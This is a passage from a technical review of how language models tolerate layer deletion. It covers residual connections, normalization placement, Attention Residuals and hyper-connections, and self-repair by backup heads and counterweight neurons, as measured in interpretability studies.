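| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 9.2% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 11.0% | 61.8% | 186.9% |

Which layers are removed matters at least as much as how many. Removing any three layers leaves one path in eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers 10, 11 and 25 raised perplexity by 28%, while removing layers 2, 3 and 5 raised it by 490%.

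### How later layers respond when an earlier one is missing

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the interactions between layers directly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and compared each later layer's output with its output in the intact model:

relative change = ‖output in the intact run − output in the damaged run‖ / ‖output in the intact run‖

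For neighbouring layers, the numerator is the size of Δg, the change in the output of layer g when the layer before it, f, is removed. For layers further apart, it also includes the changes in the outputs of the layers between them. Each value is the maximum over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems, which makes small values more convincing, although ten problems is a small sample.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but damaged the final prediction about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to make important contributions that depend little on one another, so the ensemble view roughly fits that half of the model but not the first.

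Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The layers in the second half seem to mainly adjust the prediction for the next token and rarely compute anything that later tokens use.

If models solve hard problems by combining intermediate results, they should use the later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in competition maths problems of increasing difficulty, or in questions that require chaining several facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations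 over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to Qwen-2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. One of their definitions of effective depth is the point where layers stop opposing what is already in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. This usually came 56–75% of the way through the model, with no consistent change for larger models, harder tasks or models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Two other definitions, based on when the prediction decoded from the stream approaches the final one, mostly put the point at 75–97%, slightly later in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For example, one measure gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an effective depth of 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on GSM8K.

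Layers that only refine the next prediction are still very important for maths. Refinement can decide which digit ranks first, and the model takes each digit it writes as input for everything that follows. A layer can therefore affect later tokens through the written text even if it barely affects them through the residual stream.

### Why a low effective depth does not mean wasted layers

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) define effective depth differently, as one divided by the similarity between the streams after different layers, averaged over all pairs of layers. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and the average includes each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. The effective depth is 1 if all L streams are identical and L if they are entirely unrelated. It was between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers.

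It would be easy to conclude that such models use only one or two of their layers. Gahtan and colleagues show why that is wrong. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the others, so no layer repeats another's work. The stream after layer 20 contains the ten updates already present after layer 10, plus ten new ones, so the similarity of the two streams is 10/20. In general, the similarity between layer i and a later layer j is i/j. Averaging over all pairs gives (L + 1)/2L, so the effective depth is

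2L / (L + 1)

This is below 2 no matter how many layers the network has. The value is low because the network adds each output to a running sum, which makes successive streams similar even when the outputs are completely different.

For 32 layers, the formula gives an effective depth of 1.94. The measured value is about 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 1.1 for the same architecture with random weights. Gahtan and colleagues tested sixteen models and found that fifteen fell 20–44% below the formula's value, a gap they attribute mostly to correlation between the layers' updates. They also distinguish effective depth from the share of layers a model needs. Effective depth may be only 3–5% of the layer count when pruning can remove 25–50% of the layers, and changes in it were a poor guide to which layers could be removed.

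A similar objection applies to part of Csordás and colleagues' argument that language models use depth inefficiently. They found that later layers' outputs are small relative to the residual stream, but the stream is a growing sum, so this is likely even if the later layers do useful work. The skipping experiments are stronger evidence because they measure how layers affect each other's outputs.

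### Gradual loss and sharp loss

The path view predicts performance to decline gradually on average, because the share of surviving paths falls smoothly with each deletion. Moderate pruning often has this effect, and the loss of the healed models did rise slowly. But when Gromov and colleagues pruned models without healing them, the loss rose fairly sharply to the level of random guessing, at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed.

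The path view doesn't by itself predict a sharp loss on multi-step tasks, because deleting a given set of layers breaks the same paths whether the model is completing an everyday story or doing arithmetic. Explaining the loss requires the added assumption that multi-step tasks rely on longer paths, which are more likely to break. Deleting 8 of 32 layers leaves 75% of the paths through one layer, but only 21% of those through five layers and 3% of those through ten.

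Some evidence supports this assumption. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which performance did not degrade gradually when Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, which removes every path through more than one of them. However, Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use more depth on harder problems. Models can also lose much of their ability at maths when one particular layer is removed, even though deleting any single layer breaks exactly half of the paths. This suggests that some layers are specialised. Errors that build up over a long written answer can add to the damage, even if the model does not rely on long paths.

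## Experiments that change the architecture or the training

Almost every network in the deletion experiments so far had residual connections, so those experiments cannot show that the connections cause the tolerance. The VGG network that broke after one deletion lacked them, but it also had far fewer layers than the residual network it was compared with. A better test would train several networks that differ in only one respect and then damage them all in the same way. Several studies come close to this, though some only measure how well the altered network trains, without deleting any layers.

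### Training transformers without some of the connections

Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained small GPT-style models with residual connections around both the attention heads and the MLP, around only one, and around neither. Where a connection is missing, the output of the attention heads or the MLP replaces the residual stream instead of adding to it.

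The first results looked clean. A 10-million-parameter model that learned Shakespeare character by character reached a loss of 1.48 with both connections. The other three versions all stopped at about 3.35, which is roughly what a model gets by knowing only how common each character is. A 124-million-parameter model trained on web text showed the same pattern. Babariya then repeated the comparison with a second implementation and got a different answer:

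| Connections kept | First implementation, 10M | Second implementation, 10M | Second implementation, 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.475 | 1.499 | 4.577 |
| Attention only | 3.353 | 1.580 | 6.037 |
| MLP only | 3.348 | 3.350 | 7.569 |
| Neither | 3.352 | 3.356 | 7.584 |

In the second implementation, removing the MLP's residual connection raised the small model's loss by only 0.08, while removing the attention heads' connection still did about as much harm as removing both. The two programs differ in their learning-rate schedules, how they compute attention, whether the embedding and unembedding share weights, and whether they reuse the same validation text at every check. Babariya did not vary these one at a time, so it is unknown why the results differ. The second result also took some effort to confirm. A rerun on other hardware gave an average loss of 2.59, with wide variation between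 runs, before eight controlled runs gave 1.58.

These results show how much a transformer needs its residual connections to learn. Most of the models without them performed too poorly for a deletion test to mean much. The exception is the small model that kept only the residual connections around attention. Deleting its layers one at a time would show whether a transformer can still tolerate deletion with half of its residual connections gone, but Babariya did not try this.

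The plain residual stream is also hard to replace when layers have another way to read earlier outputs. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) built a model in which each layer reads from both the stream and a separate store of earlier layers' outputs. Its perplexity was 0.78 lower than that of an ordinary transformer of about the same size. Perplexity was 0.09 higher than the ordinary transformer's when they kept the store but removed the addition after each layer, and 1.10 higher when the layers read only from the store.

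### Normalizing before or after the addition

A milder change keeps the residual connections and moves the normalization layer. The original transformer and BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, normalize after the addition (post-norm). Most current models normalize only what the layer reads (pre-norm):

post-norm: new stream = Norm(stream + F(stream))

pre-norm: new stream = stream + F(Norm(stream))

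In a pre-norm model, each layer only adds to the residual stream, whereas in a post-norm model, each normalization also rescales everything earlier layers have added.

Suppose each attention or MLP block adds an output of size 1 in an unrelated direction. In a post-norm network, the residual stream always has size 1 when a block's output is added, so the new output counts for as much as everything before it. Removing that block turns the stream by 45 degrees at any depth. A pre-norm stream keeps growing. After 24 blocks it holds 24 outputs of equal size, so removing the last one turns it by only about 12 degrees.

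Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, trained pre-norm and post-norm versions of BERT with otherwise standard settings. When they randomly dropped half of the layers during training, the post-norm model got much worse, and its training diverged at higher learning rates. The pre-norm model ended with only a slightly higher validation loss. They also compared each layer's input with its output, and found that the upper layers of the pre-norm model came to change their input very little as training went on, while the post-norm layers continued to change theirs considerably. Zhang and He explain this with Greff and colleagues' idea that successive layers refine the same estimate.

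This is a fairly clean comparison, but dropping layers during training is different from deleting them afterwards. The post-norm model was harder to train even with all its layers, because its gradients shrank towards the early layers, so its failure may reflect unstable training more than dependence on particular layers.

Newer post-norm designs avoid much of that instability by multiplying the stream by a factor α before adding the layer's output. In a 32-layer model, α is about 2.8 in the DeepNorm design and 64 in KEEL. With outputs of size 1, removing a block would turn the stream by about 19 degrees in DeepNorm and by less than one degree in KEEL. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared both with pre-norm models of the same size, about 400 million weights, trained on the same text with a learning rate tuned for each design. Skipping or swapping layers in the last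 three quarters of the network disturbed DeepNorm and KEEL no more than the pre-norm models. So normalizing after the addition does not by itself make a transformer fragile. The weight each addition gives to the existing stream seems to matter more.

### Letting layers choose among earlier outputs

*DepthBench* also includes designs that replace the fixed sum altogether. An ordinary residual stream gives every earlier output a weight of one. With Attention Residuals, the input to a block is a weighted average:

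input to block t = Σᵢ αₜᵢ oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the output of an earlier block i (or the embedding), and the weights αₜᵢ add up to one. Su (2026) explains in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* that each block has a learned query vector, and an earlier output gets more weight the better it matches the query. A version that uses fewer computing resources groups consecutive layers, sums the outputs in each group, and weights the sums instead. Kimi K3, a 93-layer language model, uses this version with eight groups.

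Hyper-connections keep several parallel residual streams (four in these experiments). Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes to all of them, and a small matrix mixes the streams between layers.

Wang and colleagues deleted single layers from models with 400 million weights and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the pre-norm model, deleting the first layer reduced accuracy by far the most, and deleting most later layers had little effect. The model with hyper-connections behaved similarly. The model with Attention Residuals was sensitive to deletions over a wider range of layers and depended strongly on its first and last layers.

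They also ran two tests on pairs of layers in the last three quarters of 32-layer models. In one, they skipped a layer and checked whether a later layer's output changed by more than 45%. In the other, they swapped two layers and checked whether the loss changed by more than 15%. At these losses, a 15% increase raises perplexity by about half.

| Design | Pairs above the skip threshold | Pairs above the swap threshold | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
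|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1% | 8% | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 7% | 35% | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Attention Residuals | 16% | 46% | 2.751 | 2.718 |

The 32-layer models are narrower than the 16-layer ones to keep the total number of weights about the same. Extra depth made the pre-norm model slightly worse and the other two better, which suggests that the less interchangeable layers were more useful. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the gaps between the designs are large.

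This is the most direct evidence so far that the fixed sum contributes to tolerance. It also counts against explaining tolerance by the number of paths. With Attention Residuals, every block can still read every earlier output directly, so the network has as many paths as an ordinary one, and only the weights on the paths differ. The attention weights add up to one, so removing one output raises the weights of all the others, whereas in a fixed sum they stay at one.

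Hyper-connections made a model much more sensitive to swapping layers but hardly more sensitive to deleting them. Garcia similarly found, when comparing ordinary models, that a model that tolerates one kind of damage may not tolerate another.

The constrained form of hyper-connections, mHC, was also much less sensitive to swaps than the unconstrained form. It requires every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to one, which keeps the streams from exploding. Repeated mixing tends to average the streams together. Wang and colleagues multiplied the mixing matrices across all the layers and found that 1.4 to 1.7 of four distinct directions survived for mHC, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 for ordinary hyper-connections. A deep mHC model is therefore closer to having a single residual stream.

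### Removing streams and links

Two studies ablate parts of these new residual connections instead of whole layers. In *Ablate and Rescue*, William Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams. One layer at a time, they set two streams to zero, measured the KL divergence from the intact model, and then restored one of the two. Restoring a stream recovered 58% to 84% of the divergence, averaged over layers. When restoring either stream of a pair recovers much of the divergence, as with streams 0 and 2 (75% and 81%), they take this as a sign that the two hold redundant information.

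Recovery at this level is weak evidence of redundancy. Restoring one of the two ablated streams is the same as ablating only the other, so the experiment compares removing one stream with removing two. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the scores. If two streams each shift the scores by the same amount in the same direction, removing one causes a quarter of the divergence that removing both does. This counts as 75% recovery even though neither stream makes up for the other. If the shifts are unrelated, recovery is 50%. Zeroing half of the streams is not a small change, so the rule is only a rough guide, and there may still be redundancy. Peng and colleagues also froze the mixing matrices at their values from the intact run, so the model could not respond by mixing the streams differently.

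*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studied a 28-layer model that uses the grouped version of Attention Residuals. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one kind of source from every weighted average and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. Removing the embedding lowered the log probability of the right answer by 7.25, and accuracy fell from 54% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Removing the most recently completed group of layers lowered the log probability by only 0.08, although that group received about 9% of the weight. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came through MLPs in the first third of the network.

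*DepthBench* offers a possible explanation for why the embedding matters. In grouped models, layers before the end of the first group put almost no weight on each other's outputs and kept reading from the embedding. Learned connections can therefore make some links essential and leave others nearly unused. Javadov notes that a link with no measurable effect may still carry information that other links can supply, a form of backup that the experiment did not test for.

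### The same connections with different layers

Models with the usual fixed sum also differ in how well they tolerate changes to their layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained several models of the same width and a depth of 24 layers on about 400 billion tokens. One had 24 separate layers. Another, the fully looped model, had four layers and ran them in order six times. The two models have the same residual connections and the same number of paths (2²⁴), but swapping layers in the middle of the network lowered the looped model's accuracy far more than the ordinary model's. This happened on LAMBADA and on a task that requires tracking the values of variables through a series of assignments.

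A third model had four separate layers at the start, four at the end, and four in the middle that ran four times. It was about as tolerant of swaps as the ordinary model. One likely reason is that a fully looped model has to use the same four layers throughout, so none of them can specialise in the work that only the first or last layers do. The first layers of a language model are the hardest to replace.

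The comparison is not fully controlled, because the fully looped model has a sixth as many layer weights and a higher loss on held-out text (2.12, against 1.96 for the ordinary model and 2.05 for the partly looped one). Kapl and colleagues also tested a model that started shallow and grew during training by duplicating its middle layers. It relied more on its later layers than the ordinary model did but matched its loss and its tolerance to swaps, so a model can make greater use of depth without becoming fragile.

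The training objective may matter too. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) gives the share of GSM8K accuracy that models of 7 to 8 billion weights kept after losing some layers:

| Model | Type | Two layers skipped | Four layers skipped |
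|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | diffusion | 95% | 94% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | diffusion | 91% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | next-token | 82% | 42% |

All three models have residual connections. LLaDA might be more robust because a later pass can correct an earlier one, but Dream also works in several passes, and it kept less of its accuracy than Qwen when four layers were skipped. The models also differ in training data and other respects, so the table shows only that models with the same kind of connection can respond very differently to the same damage.

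### Gradient fan-in

Residual connections could also produce redundancy indirectly, by affecting what each layer learns. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, start from the gradient that reaches layer l of a network with N layers:

gₗ = g_N + Σₖ Jₖᵀ gₖ₊₁, for k from l to N − 1

The term g_N comes directly through the residual connections, and each later layer adds one more term through its own derivatives Jₖ. Early layers therefore get their gradient from more sources than late layers do. Including the output head, layer l has N − l + 2 sources, which they call the gradient fan-in. In an eight-layer model, this falls from 9 for the first layer to 2 for the last. They propose that late layers learn less because their gradient contains less varied information, and that this makes them redundant.

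In a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion weights, deleting a layer after training hurt performance more if its gradients had been larger during training, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation was 0.83 in a ResNet-50 image network. Gradient size was also useful for choosing which layer to prune. Deleting the language model's layer with the smallest gradients raised perplexity from 17.9 to 19.8, while deleting the layer that changed the residual stream least raised it to 21.9.

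The first of two experiments meant to separate the size of the gradient from its sources rescaled every layer's gradient to the same size during training. The late layers became even less important. But the optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its own recent size, so a steady change of scale has little effect on what a layer learns. Babariya saw the same property when multiplying layer outputs by a constant between 0.25 and 4, which made no difference to the loss curves because AdamW compensated within about 200 steps. Equalizing the gradients was therefore unlikely to make the late layers more important, whatever the reason for their redundancy.

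In the second experiment, Ahmad and colleagues took an eight-layer model and ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times, with shared weights. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. After training, deleting any of them did more damage than deleting one of the first four. This agrees with their prediction, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that deleting a layer that runs five times presumably removes five of the network's 17 steps. That should do more damage regardless of how the layer learned its weights. Skipping only one repetition would be a fairer test.

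Attention Residuals offer another test, because every later block reads each output directly and so sends a gradient back to it. The number of gradient sources falls with depth, as in an ordinary network, yet the late layers in *DepthBench* were much less interchangeable. The number of sources therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the weight of each source might still matter.

### Self-repair under different residual designs

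No published experiment appears to vary the wiring or scale of residual connections and measure the self-repair of individual heads. The skip test in *DepthBench* measures how much later layers change, but not whether the change makes up for the missing layer or adds to the damage. *Ablate and Rescue* ablates whole streams and includes no model with ordinary connections for comparison.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) comes closest to changing the architecture or the training, with an experiment on GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The experiment ablates the attention heads that normally supply the answer in a name-completion task while holding the divisor of every normalization layer at its value from the intact run. The known backup heads kept 81% of the extra contribution they make when the divisors are free to change, so changes in the divisors explain little of this backup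 behaviour. However, the experiment modifies a model that had already learned its heads with ordinary residual connections.

A proper test would train matched models that differ only in the residual design. One could compare pre-norm models with Attention Residuals, or multiply each layer's output by a constant λ that differs between models. The second option would vary the connection's strength gradually, which is useful because models with no connection barely train. The constant would have to stay fixed, and the researchers would need to check that the optimizer had not cancelled it by making the layers' weights larger. Each design would need several training runs, because Babariya's results varied so much between runs. Wang and colleagues have released their code and trained models, which would make a good starting point.

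Researchers would also have to adapt the measurement of direct effects to each design. With Attention Residuals, a head's output passes through a learned weight before it reaches the unembedding, and ablating the head changes that weight. In a post-norm model, the output passes through every later normalization. Researchers would have to freeze these weights and normalization divisors when measuring the direct effect, and let them change when measuring the total effect.

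Experiments that vary λ would also have to report separately how much of the recovery comes from the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda note that a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shrinks the stream, and the normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Changing λ changes the size of one head's output relative to the stream, which could change the measured self-repair even if no other head responds differently.

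Finally, the heads being compared should have similar direct effects, and the models should have similar losses. Otherwise a design could appear to have less self-repair only because its heads have smaller direct effects or because the model is worse overall. If backup behaviour grew steadily with the strength of the residual connection under these conditions, that would be good evidence that the architecture helps produce it.

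## Self-repair measured in language models

Measurements of self-repair compare what each later component contributes before and after an ablation, and so can locate where a missing effect comes back.

### The Hydra effect in whole layers

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as a sentence about the baseball player Honus Wagner that ends before naming his sport. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

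"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on an output token's logit, then ablated the layers one at a time by replacing their outputs with activations from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the last layers, so a layer's direct effect was a poor predictor of how much its removal would lower the logit.

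To find out why, they measured all the direct effects again in the ablated run. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

They then added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

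The fit was closest at layer 23, where the relation between an ablation's effect and the response to it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how complete the recovery was. If every ablation led to a recovery of exactly 70%, the relation would explain all the variance, but 30% of the logit would still be missing. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs reducing the logit less than they normally do, rather than from one attention layer taking over from another. Attention layers played a larger part after ablations earlier in the network.

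The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suggested that dropout caused them, since a network trained with random parts missing might learn redundant ones. But Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout or random layer skipping, so self-repair requires neither.

McGrath and colleagues use a small example to separate erasure from a switch that turns on when an earlier component fails. A component normally contributes x = u, and a later component responds with f, so the output is x + f. Ablation sets x to zero. In erasure, f = −x, so the output is zero with or without the ablation. With the switch, f is zero when x = u and becomes u when x is anything else, so the output is u with or without the ablation.

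A third rule, f = u − x, would also keep the output at u, with the later component supplying whatever is missing. It agrees with the switch when x = u and when x = 0, so a full ablation can't distinguish them. If half of x were removed, the switch would add all of u and overshoot, while the third rule would add u/2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, a smaller intervention than removing a whole layer. They used resample ablation on text from the Pile, which is broader than factual prompts, with a million tokens for the smaller models.

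One study measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest, because a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model, although the final normalization's rescaling alone could account for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Repair was generally incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still reduced the model's performance somewhat. An informal observation was that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired.

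Self-repair varies a lot from token to token around these averages. For each of four heads in Pythia 410M, they plotted the result on 5,000 tokens. On some tokens, the model recovered almost none of the head's lost effect. On others, the logit rose when they removed a head that had been raising it. For one head with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect barely predicted how much the logit changed when they removed the head. They concluded that rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired" are false, and that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain self-repair.

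They traced one repair mechanism, a weakening of MLP opposition to the right token, to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia 160M and, on the tokens where that layer repaired most, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the right token's logit, so the opposition came from only a few of its neurons.

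In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. This figure is high partly because the most responsive neuron was picked separately for each token. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled. The neurons that repaired most varied between prompts, and in Pythia 160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

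### Backup heads in a name-completion task

The most detailed account of self-repair comes from one task in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people, say Mary and John, and breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave something, so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified which of its 144 attention heads do this. Three main heads copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads do so when the main ones are missing. The measure is the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name.

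The researchers behind *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the output of the three main heads to zero and added up the direct effects of each group on the margin:

| Heads | Intact model | Main heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| All heads | +2.31 | +2.07 | −0.24 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

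The margin fell by 0.28, compared with the 2.52 predicted from the direct effects, so the model recovered almost 90% of the predicted loss. Repair on ordinary text is typically far less complete.

The backup heads supplied less than half of the recovery. The 133 other heads went from lowering the margin to raising it, and this change was slightly larger than the backups' increase. Some of these heads are known to lower the correct name's score in the intact model. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, a behaviour called copy suppression. When the main heads stop promoting "Mary", this head has less to suppress.

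A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers removed the main heads and held chosen other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond. Holding the eight backup heads fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The drop would have been about twice as large if nothing else had adjusted. Holding fixed the eight heads whose direct effect on the margin had grown most, a set that repeatedly included head 10.7, lowered the margin by 1.62. Much of the repair therefore came from heads outside the eight known backups, and reduced suppression was probably a large part of it.

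Ablating the three main heads and eight backup heads one at a time lowers the margin by amounts that sum to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. A random set of eleven heads shows no such excess. Ablating only the main heads lowers the margin by 0.28, and ablating only the backups lowers it by 0.30, so the excess appears only when both groups are ablated.

### A score for finding backup heads

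*Conditional Co-Ablation* is named after a method for finding such heads without knowing them in advance. The user supplies the main heads. For every other head, the method measures how much ablating it changes the output, first with the main heads in place and then with them removed. The score is the second amount minus the first:

score = size of effect with the main heads removed − size of effect with them present

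The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Shifting all logits equally therefore counts as no effect, and tokens with very low probability in the intact model contribute little.

The researchers tested how well the score separates the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. A randomly chosen backup had a 0.941 chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen other head, where a useless score would give 0.5. Measuring the effect only after removing the main heads lowered this to 0.758, because heads that matter in both conditions also rank high. The best standard method that examines only the intact model gave 0.665.

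Removing any three important heads might expose the same backups, so they needed a control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real main heads in damage to the margin, size of the change in output, and depth in the network. When they treated these sets as the main heads, the measure fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on the size of the disturbance.

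The ranking is less decisive than its score of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, though the list of eight known backups may be incomplete. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name, which requires no ablation, gives 0.96. The researchers prove that no measure of each head in the intact model can detect a perfectly dormant backup, one whose removal changes nothing while the main heads are working. The real backup heads are not dormant, since they already attend to the right name and together add 0.57 to the margin.

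Evidence beyond this task is weaker. For four groups of heads and three sentence templates each, the researchers compared the scores with how much each head contributed to repair, measured by holding it fixed. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten heads with the highest scores. In every model, this hurt the copying of repeated text more than removing ten random heads did. But removing the next ten induction heads did more damage in three of the eight models, and one gradient-based method did about as well as the score on average.

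### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues object to how all these studies disturb the model. Deleting a component shows the model's response at a single value of that component, which nobody chose deliberately. They propose varying the value along a scale.

In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. They made pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted, and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for a little over half of this margin.

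Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, gives no indication of which statement the model is reading. On the dose axis, a statement's own value is λ = +1, the midpoint is λ = 0, and the partner's value is λ = −1. Replacing the activation with any value v corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. Zero ablation sets v to 0. On the true statement Δ is −4, so the dose is −2, and the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement itself. On the false statement Δ is +4 and the dose is +2, so the ablation strengthens the correct signal. The same operation reverses the signal in one case and amplifies it in the other. Mean ablation is close to 0 on average, but can land far from it on pairs whose two values are close together.

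They then measured how later parts of the model respond at each dose. Their units are directions in the residual stream that a component writes to, mostly single MLP neurons, with some finer parts of attention heads. They chose them from the weights alone, looking for directions that raise or lower words like "true", "wrong" and "lie". To get a direction's contribution E at a given dose, they swapped its activation for the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the direction supports the right answer. Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, they found that the contributions lie close to a straight line:

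E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the direction contributes when the core gives no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly it follows the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive slope passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

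Three neurons with good fits show what this covers. The contributions below come from the fitted lines:

| Neuron | own | γ | Core intact (λ = +1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27, neuron 15192 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

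The first neuron always works against the right answer, but less so as the core's signal weakens. In an ablation study, this weaker opposition would count as 1.16 of self-repair, even though the neuron never helps. The third neuron is a relay.

The slopes also appear to reflect how the network is wired. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes into the residual stream with the weights through which the direction reads it. Slopes tended to be larger when the match was better, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model, but the match doesn't predict a slope's sign. The same opposing neurons also eased in the versions of the four models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create the behaviour.

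They fitted the lines to three doses (+1, 0 and −1) and then checked them at +½ and −½, where the typical error was about 9% of the direction's range. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the check is stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is straight. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the line's squared error. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

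The count of 52 counterweights also says little about how common they are, since the directions came from a search for particular words.

### The same law on the name task

Ahmad and colleagues also ran their test on GPT-2 Small's name task, which allows a direct comparison with *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used two of the three main heads as the core, and pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten heads known to take part in the task are in later layers and can respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes.

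Head 10.7, which suppresses the predicted token, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, and the slopes of the other nine heads add up to about half of head 10.7's. This fits the accounting above, in which heads outside the known backups did much of the repair.

Two known backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes within two standard errors of zero here. Yet *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents head 10.6 as its example of a dormant backup, because its direct effect on the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main heads are removed. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets three heads to zero and measures the direct effect, while the other study gradually moves two heads towards the other name and measures a total effect. The slope result also depends on how the reference values are chosen, since all ten heads passed under a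 second way of choosing them.

Initially, head 11.10's response was not linear, and its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head reads the core's signal largely through head 10.7, which was itself responding. When the researchers added head 10.7 to the core, so that it could no longer respond independently, head 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost four times as steep. Counterweights can therefore hide one another's responses, and ablating a single component may show only part of what depends on it.

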